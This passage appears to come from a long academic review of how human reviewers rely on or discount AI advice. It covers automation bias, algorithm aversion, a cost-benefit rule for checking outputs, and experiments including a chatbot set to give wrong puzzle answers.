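Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in a trust game. Players saw a partner's record and formed their own view before deciding whether to cooperate. Among those who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they received advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had clearly considered the evidence against cooperating, but they may have assumed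 that the AI had information that wasn't in the record.

People can also defer to an aid they don't trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour reliably. They still preferred to use the tools, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't class this as automation bias, but it also lets wrong outputs through.

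### Clinical decisions and the effort of verification

Medical studies provide evidence from harder tasks than reading a gauge. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on clinical decision support (software that suggests a diagnosis or warns about a prescription), along with studies from other fields. The review covered 74 papers and described automation bias as "fairly robust and generic", according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. The review's pooled risk ratio was 1.26, meaning wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

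If clinicians working alone would get 30% of a set of cases wrong, that ratio implies they would get about 38% wrong with bad advice. The corresponding ratio for missed events in Skitka's experiment is about 14, but this exaggerates the difference. The unaided students missed almost nothing, so even a moderate number of misses with the aid produced a large ratio. Clinicians make many more errors unaided.

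Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, questioned whether automation bias occurs only when people have competing tasks. They found it in single tasks, usually diagnosis, where the aid's advice was complicated to verify. A doctor checking an automated reading of a heart trace may have to read the whole trace, which is the work the aid was meant to save, whereas a pilot can check some warnings by glancing at a gauge. They therefore associated the bias with mental effort in general. They also cautioned that few studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with an unaided control group.

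*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or, as a control, no alerts. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors. When the system failed to flag a prescribing error, omission errors rose by between 24.5% and 33.3% over the control condition, depending on the version of the task. When the system raised a false alarm, commission error rates ranged from 51.7% to 65.8%.

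Neither interruptions nor a more complex task changed the amount of bias, which does not fit well with an explanation based on mental effort. Students spent a smaller share of their time checking drug references when they had alerts, and those who spent less time checking made more errors.

An experiment with radiologists tests whether expertise helps. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard classification for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

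| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still read fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. These figures compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with accuracy without suggestions. If the right suggestions raised accuracy above that unaided level, the gap between the columns exaggerates the harm of the wrong ones.

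### Whether it is a mistake to trust a usually correct aid

Deferring to a usually correct aid can be the best policy. The human factors researcher Neville Moray pointed out that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored badly. Nobody can watch every instrument all the time. Suppose the best policy is to check one event in five, chosen at random. A person who follows it perfectly will still miss about four fifths of the failures that only a check would reveal.

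Researchers can test for complacency by recording which readings someone checks and comparing how often they check with an optimal rate. That rate depends on how often the aid fails, how much time or effort a check takes, and how much harm a missed failure does. Complacency then means checking less often than the optimal rate, whether or not the person misses a failure. This is the right test in principle, but error counts alone are not enough to apply it. Outside a laboratory, the failure rate and the harm from a miss may both be unknown.

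Even without a sampling rate, there is good reason to think the students in Skitka's experiment checked the gauges too little. The gauges were always accurate and were on the same screen as the aid. Judging by their tracking scores and reported effort, the students who neglected the gauges gained nothing by it.

The same objection is harder to answer for strong automation bias. A pathologist who is unsure of their own estimate may reasonably prefer the AI's, and Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that people trust an aid too much whenever they rely on it more than its abilities warrant, however unsure they feel. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that an AI's data underrepresent gig workers but accepts its assessment of a gig worker because it has usually been accurate.

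The loan officer seems to have made a mistake, because the officer knew of a weakness that applied to this case. The pathologists may have had no such warning. Calling their 38 harmful changes biased judges the changes by their outcome rather than the strategy behind them. The split of 38 harmful changes to 29 helpful ones is also close enough to even that chance could explain it.

### Cockpit aids and conversational AI

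Macnamara (2026) highlights the types of system in which researchers first identified automation bias. The aid in Skitka's simulator, for example, could announce only a few kinds of event. A conversational AI differs from that aid in several ways that affect how far the older findings apply.

The students in the simulator could check the aid by looking at gauges elsewhere on the screen, which they knew to be accurate. A reviewer who reads an AI's answer to a legal or scientific question usually has no such independent evidence at hand and must find other sources and understand them. That takes more effort and may still not settle the question. If effort discourages checking, people should defer to conversational AI more often than the students deferred to the aid.

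A conversational AI also gives reasons for its advice. These might help a reviewer notice an error, because the reviewer can spot a flaw in the argument and, unlike with a warning light, ask follow-up questions. But reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In experiments with an older kind of aid, Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they had been told the aid made twice as many errors as they did. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

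An AI's reliability is also harder to learn. The simulator's aid did the same small job throughout, so people could use its record to judge how likely it was to be right about the next event. A conversational AI may answer one question well and fail on another that looks similar, and the good answer could lead a reviewer not to check the bad one.

### What reviewers should do if the deference account is right

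On this account, reviewers' most serious error will be accepting wrong outputs from an AI that is usually right. Mercier instead expects people to err mainly by rejecting good information. Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes should not be enough to prevent over-reliance, since the students in Skitka's study relied too much on their aid even though they knew it was imperfect and underestimated its accuracy.

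Over-reliance should be greatest when outputs take a lot of work to check and when reviewers have other work to do at the same time. It should also grow as the AI improves. Suppose one model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and its reviewers catch half of them. Its successor makes only 20, but its reviewers check less and catch a tenth. Missed errors fall from 50 to 18, so the better model is still safer overall, but its reviewers contribute very little to that safety because they catch only 2 errors, down from 50.

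Reviewers will probably also miss problems that the AI leaves out. If an AI critic lists three bugs in a program, a reviewer may check those three carefully and never look for a fourth. This would be an omission error, and it would not appear in a record of which listed bugs the reviewer checked.

The attentional account also predicts that a reviewer who reads the evidence but gives the AI the benefit of the doubt will have a higher criterion but about the same sensitivity, while one who has stopped reading the evidence will lose sensitivity, at least among outputs the AI has endorsed. Showing the contrary evidence directly to the reviewer who has stopped reading should restore much of the lost sensitivity if the bias is weak, and much less if it is strong.

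## The case that both follow from the expected value of checking

Research on vigilance suggests that reviewers will question an AI's advice, while research on automated aids suggests that they will follow it. A third view is that they do both because they weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. They look closely when an error seems likely, easy to find and serious if missed, and otherwise accept the output. Jain and colleagues take this view when they describe over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits.

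### A rule for when to check

Suppose a reviewer believes an output has a chance q of being wrong. Accepting a wrong output does harm L, and a check costs k in time and effort. If there is an error, the check reveals it with probability s. Without a check, the expected loss is qL. With a check, the reviewer pays k and still misses a share 1 − s of the errors, so the expected loss is k + q(1 − s)L. Checking gives the lower loss when

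q · s · L > k

The left side is the harm that a check can be expected to prevent. With L = 100 and k = 2, the rule gives these results:

| Believed chance of error (q) | Chance that a check reveals it (s) | Expected harm prevented (q·s·L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 4.0 | Check |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Accept |

In the last row the AI is wrong as often as in the first, but its outputs are harder to assess, so the reviewer stops checking. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of error above which a check is worthwhile from 2.5% to 10%. Scalable oversight is meant for outputs that are hard to assess in this way.

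A better AI may also save work without reducing the number of errors that get through. In 1,000 outputs with a 5% error rate, a reviewer who checks everything catches 40 of the 50 errors and misses ten. If the error rate falls to 1%, the reviewer stops checking and misses all ten errors. Stopping is sensible under the rule, because checking everything would cost 2,000 and prevent only 800 in harm.

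The reviewer's incentives can make matters worse, because the reviewer does the work of checking while other people often suffer the harm. A reviewer who feels only a tenth of the harm will act as if L were 10. At an error rate of 5%, a check that takes effort worth 2 then seems to prevent harm of only 0.4, although it really prevents harm of 4. So a reviewer can correctly weigh their effort against their own share of the harm and still check too little to protect others.

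The rule leaves out that a check can lead a reviewer to reject a sound output, which should count against checking, and that a reviewer can ignore the AI and do the task alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who choose between working alone, accepting the AI's answer and verifying it. On hard tasks, users accepted wrong answers less often with a good AI than with a poor one, but they lost more compared with the best choice available to them (0.44 against 0.17 on the model's scale). With the poor AI, working alone was not much better, so accepting wrong answers did less harm.

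### Where the belief about errors comes from

The q in the rule is the reviewer's belief, which may be wrong. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on how such beliefs affect people's use of machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

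Trust also has to vary with the AI's capability and the task. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far it attaches to a particular function or moment. A reviewer whose trust has poor specificity applies one estimate of the error rate to everything an AI produces, but error rates vary widely. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) cites a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without consulting the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Physicians who audited public chatbots judged 5–13% of the chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. The two audits covered different systems, but they show why a general impression of AI's quality would be a poor guide to any particular output.

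In Lee and See's model, reliance depends on trust but also on workload, effort, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability, several of which correspond to terms in the checking rule. They cite an experiment in which people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, while people in other studies who had several tasks missed more. The rule fits this result, because people with other work give up more when they stop to check, but the attentional account of automation bias fits it equally well.

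People may also check sources they trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) challenges the assumption that checking simply rises as trust falls. The expected-value rule does not need that assumption, because a small chance of error can justify a check when the harm is large or the check is easy. *Verification Without Distrust* also notes that people can't independently verify the advice of many decision-support systems in time, whereas chatbot users can quickly search for other sources, regenerate an answer or ask for an explanation. These checks may differ in value. Asking the same chatbot again takes little effort, but it reveals little if the chatbot repeats its mistake.

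A reviewer's mistaken belief about the AI's error rate is hard to correct once checking stops. In Biswas's model, users learn how reliable the AI is mainly by verifying its answers, and unverified answers leave them with too favourable an impression. With the values in the first row of the table, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 5% would never check, and so might never discover the mistake. Lee and See also describe the opposite problem, in which people who distrust a system don't use it and so don't see the successes that might change their minds.

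### How far to believe the advice

Before deciding whether to check, a reviewer has to combine the AI's answer with what they already think. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability the reviewer gave to "yes" beforehand. Let r be the adviser's reliability, meaning the chance that it answers correctly whichever answer is true. If the adviser says yes, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

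new probability of "yes" = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.75, the result is 0.225/0.400, or about 0.56. The reviewer leaned towards "no" and now leans slightly towards "yes". The reviewer has weighed both opinions, though an observer who sees only the switch might call it deference. If the adviser's reliability were 0.6, the result would be 0.39 and the reviewer would stay with "no". In general, the reviewer should switch when r is greater than 1 − p.

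The result also gives the chance of error needed for the checking rule. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and answers "yes", with L, k and s as in the first row of the table. A reviewer who thought "yes" was 70% likely before seeing the answer faces a 2.2% chance of error. A check would prevent harm of about 1.8, less than its cost of 2, so the reviewer accepts the answer. A reviewer who thought "yes" was 30% likely faces a 10.9% chance of error. A check would prevent harm of 8.8, so this reviewer checks. The rule reproduces a central claim of epistemic vigilance, that people scrutinise messages that clash with what they believe.

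The formula applies only when the reviewer's and the adviser's errors are independent. If both relied on the same misleading article, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

The most direct experiments on the third view varied how much work it took to check an AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants. In the main task, people chose which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. The experimenters did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback during the test phase.

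The mazes were easy (a 10 × 10 grid), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze. A third group got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which were much harder to follow.

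Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions. This measure is looser than a comparison with an unaided baseline because it includes mistakes people would have made alone. The table gives their main comparisons. The differences are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and an interval that excludes zero is good evidence of a difference.

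| Mazes | Condition expected to produce more acceptance of wrong suggestions | Compared with | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and easy | Medium maze, exit only | Easy maze, exit only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy | Exit only | Highlighted route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Exit only | Highlighted route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | Exit only | Highlighted route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
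| Medium | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written route | Highlighted route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard | Bonus of $0.01 per correct maze | Bonus of $0.50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to solve a larger maze to check them. Highlighting the route helped in hard mazes, where it saved the most work, and made little difference in easy ones. Written directions did no better than showing the exit alone. An explanation evidently helps when it makes an error easier to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws a similar distinction for chatbots between links to sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

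In a small exploratory study, the experimenters coloured the suggested route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. People can evidently reject an AI's advice when its error is obvious, though 15 people are too few to show that the true acceptance rate is zero.

In the bonus study, all 114 participants did hard mazes for bonuses of both 1 cent and 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the larger bonus. This supports the checking rule's prediction that people check more when the stakes are higher, but it doesn't confirm how much more. In the rule, multiplying the harm of a wrong answer by 50 has the same effect as dividing the effort of checking by 50, which might suggest a very large drop in accepted errors. However, participants may also have wanted to do well for its own sake,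 in which case the total value of a correct answer rose by much less than fiftyfold.

The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose repeatedly between receiving 100 credits and seeing only the AI's suggestion, or receiving fewer credits and also seeing an explanation. The experimenters adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which people were indifferent between the two options. People were willing to give up credits for explanations that saved them effort. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

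People valued the highlights more in medium mazes than in easy ones, yet the highlights did not clearly reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions in medium mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough. They had also registered two earlier studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effects did not appear large. They concluded that the "hard" version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy because participants could skim for keywords. Many participants did describe skimming, so this may well be right, but researchers who judge how hard a task was only after seeing the result can explain almost any failure this way.

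The mazes were also a favourable test of the theory, because a wrong route always crossed a wall and a careful check would always reveal the error. But a legal argument can rest on a false premise that looks no different from a true one. An explanation built on such a premise may be easy to read and still give a reviewer little chance of catching the error.

### How discounting and over-reliance can occur together

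The two older literatures seem to conflict partly because researchers in each judge people against a different benchmark. Researchers who study advice compare the weight people give it with the weight its accuracy would justify. Human factors researchers look at cases where an aid was wrong and compare people who had the aid with people who did not.

Suppose the true answer is 100, a reviewer's own estimate is 90 and the AI advises 160. The reviewer gives the advice a weight of 0.32, the average for advisers described as poor in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. The final estimate is

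90 + 0.32 × (160 − 90) = 112.4

The reviewer has moved less than a third of the way towards the advice, yet the error has grown from 10 to 12.4. In this example, any weight above 0.29 makes the reviewer worse off than having no advice. If the AI had advised 104, the same weight would have produced an estimate of 94.5, which is better than 90 but worse than adopting the advice in full. Using the same weight in both cases therefore means relying too much on the bad advice and too little on the good.

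This shows that the findings are compatible, but not that people weigh the time and effort of checking against its benefits. Someone who gave all advice a weight of 0.32 without thinking about it would produce both patterns. Evidence for the third view has to show that people change how much they check when checking takes more or less time and effort, or when its benefits change.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found both discounting and reduced effort in a single experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, and some saw an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than if they had simply followed it. They also put less effort into their own judgment in these cases, as the checking rule implies. The accuracy results combine the AI's right and wrong predictions, so they don't show how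 often people accepted the wrong ones.

The cause of the discounting fits the rule less well. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, and found that people responded about as much as they should to the AI's predictions. The fall in effort only slightly reduced the quality of that information. The effort checking takes can explain why people tried less hard, but not why they overrated their own information.

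### What would count against this view

The checking rule can fit almost any behaviour if researchers choose the values of q, s, L and k afterwards. To test the rule, they have to fix or measure those values in advance. Evidence against it would then include reviewers deferring to advice they know to be poor, when an easy check would expose the error and the error would matter to them. It would also include reviewers not checking more when the stakes rise or checking becomes easier.

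Skitka's flight simulator experiment comes close to the first of these, because the students followed most of the wrong directives from an aid they knew was imperfect, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen. A defender of the rule can reply that a mistake in a simulator had little consequence for the students. That reply would be stronger if someone had measured how much the students cared about mistakes.

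Strong automation bias poses a different problem. People who follow the aid after looking at contrary evidence can't be doing so to save effort. If they also know that the aid isn't reliable enough to outweigh that evidence, their behaviour counts against the rule.

The evidence on stakes is more favourable. Besides the maze study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for correct answers led them to override an AI's advice more often, though they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than without advice.

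People may respond to incentives in broadly the right direction without checking the optimal amount. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people in a flight simulation should have divided their attention. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable fell further short of it. This is evidence against the idea that people find the optimal amount of checking.

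Lee and See also doubt that people do the arithmetic, because expert decision-makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every option. They think trust depends heavily on feelings and rules of thumb. Reviewers could still behave roughly as the rule requires if experience had taught them when checking is worthwhile. But in the process-control experiments that Lee and See review, trust fell gradually after a fault and recovered gradually afterwards, and a model with this kind of delay accounted for 60–86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. If reviewers of AI behave the same way, they will keep checking at the old rate for a while after a developer replaces an AI model with one that makes more mistakes.

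## How people respond to advice they know comes from an AI

The checking rule starts from a reviewer's belief about how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer new to a system has little to base that belief on except knowing that the advice comes from a machine. Knowing this could make people more careful if they think AI makes things up, or less careful if they think of it as something like a calculator. Psychologists have found both reactions. Their older experiments used statistical models that forecast a number, and the newer ones use chatbots that give answers in prose and explain them.

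### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played the part of an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well business students had done. The model used the same data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and, after each, saw their own prediction, the model's and the true result. Of the other three groups, one saw only their own results, one saw only the model's, and one skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

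People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts were more accurate than people's. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts across the five studies, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 from their own.

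People lost more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in themselves after seeing their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the human and the model still bet on the human.

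These results support one prediction of the vigilance theory, that a visible failure quickly damages a source's reputation. They also fit Mercier's view that people err mainly by rejecting good information. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose whatever has the highest expected value, because many participants saw both track records and still chose the option that paid less.

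Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the paper's finding was narrower than the general distrust of algorithms that other researchers have cited it as evidence for. Participants who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human, and the aversion appeared only after participants had watched the model make mistakes. A reviewer can develop this kind of aversion only if he or she learns of the AI's errors.

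Participants in these studies also had to choose a single forecaster for all rounds. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Many reviewers can edit an AI's output as well as reject it, so they may be less averse to AI than those participants were.

### The same advice under two labels

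Logg and colleagues tested the effect of the label by giving everyone the same advice. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier estimates, and the others read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

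People also gave more weight to "algorithmic" advice when they forecast the popularity of songs or predicted whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They described the attraction experiment to researchers in the field, who predicted the opposite result.

Both groups in the weight experiment still used the advice too little. The advice was an average of 415 guesses, and people should have given it nearly all the weight, so the algorithm label reduced egocentric discounting without removing it. Because everyone received good advice, the result doesn't show whether the label makes people examine advice less closely or just expect more of it. If the label also adds 0.15 to the weight people give to bad advice, it will make their estimates worse.

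The exceptions may be the most relevant results for reviewers. People preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another adviser's, which is closer to the choice a reviewer makes. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this made them less accurate. As in the betting studies, people seem to have overrated their own judgment more than they distrusted the algorithm.

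### Preferring AI and relying on it

The largest review of these questions is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*. It combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and covers experiments that compared people's responses to AI and to humans in the same context. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task called for personalisation, meaning attention to the individual's circumstances.

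| Context | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans, and personalisation seems unnecessary | 0.27 in favour of AI | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Either condition fails | 0.50 in favour of humans | 0.37 to 0.63 |

Here d is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, in standard deviations. If responses follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.27 in favour of AI means that a randomly chosen person responding to an AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human about 58% of the time. With an effect of 0.50 in favour of humans, the figure would be about 36%. In both cases, the two groups' responses overlap a great deal.

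Jackson Lu, a co-author of the meta-analysis, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't depend on who is asking. MIT Sloan gives the examples of forecasting a product's sales and identifying the period of a painting. Much review work looks similar, since reviewers may think an AI is better than they are at checking a date or a calculation, and neither task depends on who is asking. Reviewers may therefore start out favouring an AI's advice on such tasks and being wary of it on, say, a reply to a patient.

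Vigilance would produce this pattern if people judged sources by their competence. However, the pattern concerns perceived competence, and the meta-analysis doesn't show that these perceptions are accurate. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports a separate meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes, which also found that capability is one of the characteristics that influence acceptance of AI.

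People's stated preferences also don't always match their behaviour. The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis that found a similar difference. People who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation preferred human advice, while people who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. Paid raters who score answers for others to use are in much the same position as the second group.

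None of these comparisons measures scrutiny. A reviewer who prefers a human colleague's opinion may still accept the AI's when it is the only one available. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which studies of false chatbot answers often conflate. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, and few measured doubt directly. In one of them, by Spearing and colleagues, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

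### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

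In the first study, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 were free to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

| Study 1 | Worked alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
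| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, among those who consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People over-relied on the chatbot. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 14 percentage points below the unaided baseline. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence was not significantly lower if they happened to get more wrong answers.

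Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their most widely repeated finding is that people followed wrong answers about 80% of the time, and Shaw put the figure at over 80% in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* The exact figure is 79.8%, and it covers only people in Study 1 who chose to consult the chatbot, as Shaw made clear to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. Only about half consulted it, so participants overall asked for and then adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give one.

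Across all three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. These figures include trials with deadlines and trials with bonuses.

Even the 73.2% overstates deference, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are most likely to think of on their own. Shaw and Nave would count someone as following the chatbot even if they had settled on 10 cents before asking it. People working alone also answered wrong more than half the time.

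The 14-point drop in accuracy avoids this problem but has the opposite one, because it includes people who never opened the chat. If those people did as well as the group without a chatbot, the ones who consulted it must have got about 19% right, 27 points below the baseline. The assumption is reasonable, because in the second study people who rarely used the chatbot scored about the same as people without one. But those who chose to consult it may have been worse at puzzles to begin with, in which case the chatbot lowered their accuracy by less than 27 points.

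Across both kinds of puzzle, people were right about 51% of the time with the chatbot, compared with 46% alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. If they had followed it just as readily however accurate it was, it would have needed to be right on only 36% of puzzles for them to do as well as they did alone. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy relatively little because they would often have been wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave accept that what they call surrender is not always irrational.

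Failing to check is harder to defend, because many such puzzles are easy to check once someone proposes an answer. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle. People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% against 7.3%), so some were checking, but on the whole the first study favours the deference account. A defender of the checking rule can reply that participants were not paid for right answers and so had little reason to make the effort.

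Mercier is hopeful because people readily accept correct explanations of puzzles like these. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the explanations sometimes supported the wrong answer, and people often adopted those answers too. They may have read the explanation and found it convincing, or they may not have read it. Shaw and Nave infer minimal scrutiny from people adopting the answer, so their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

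### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

The second study, with 485 people, gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people under the deadline did not use the chatbot more. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a deadline. When people did consult it, they followed wrong answers at about the same rate with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

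The checking rule predicts that people will accept more wrong answers when time is short, because they have less time to check. This result gives the prediction little support, but the test is imperfect because consulting the chatbot also took time, and Shaw and Nave counted an answer as wrong if time ran out. Rejecting a wrong answer did help less under the deadline. People under time pressure corrected only 6.2% of the wrong answers they received, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it, and more of them rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

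The third study had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| Study 3 | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
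| Correct when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as the others did, and fewer right ones. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (signal-detection sensitivity, d′, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others) and slightly readier to object (the criterion, c, was 0.8, compared with 1.0). General suspicion of the chatbot would have lowered the criterion without improving sensitivity, so these people were probably checking its answers.

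This is the best evidence in Shaw and Nave's work for the third view, because the treatment changed two of the quantities in the checking rule. The bonus made a wrong answer more costly, and when people had followed wrong advice, the feedback showed them that the chatbot could make mistakes. Because participants got both the bonus and the feedback or neither, we can't tell which mattered.

Feedback also had a different effect than in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes. When Shaw and Nave's participants saw that following the chatbot could lead to mistakes, they became more selective, and followed its right answers slightly more often than people without feedback did. This may be because people can check an answer to a puzzle immediately, whereas they can't tell whether a forecast of a student's success is wrong until the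 result comes in, so they can only decide whether to trust the forecaster.

Even with both bonuses and feedback, people followed 57.7% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them. They were 19 points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with a gap of 12 points for people without bonuses. The gap grew because bonuses and feedback improved people's unaided work more than their resistance to bad advice. Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that motivation reduced over-reliance relative to how well similar people did alone.

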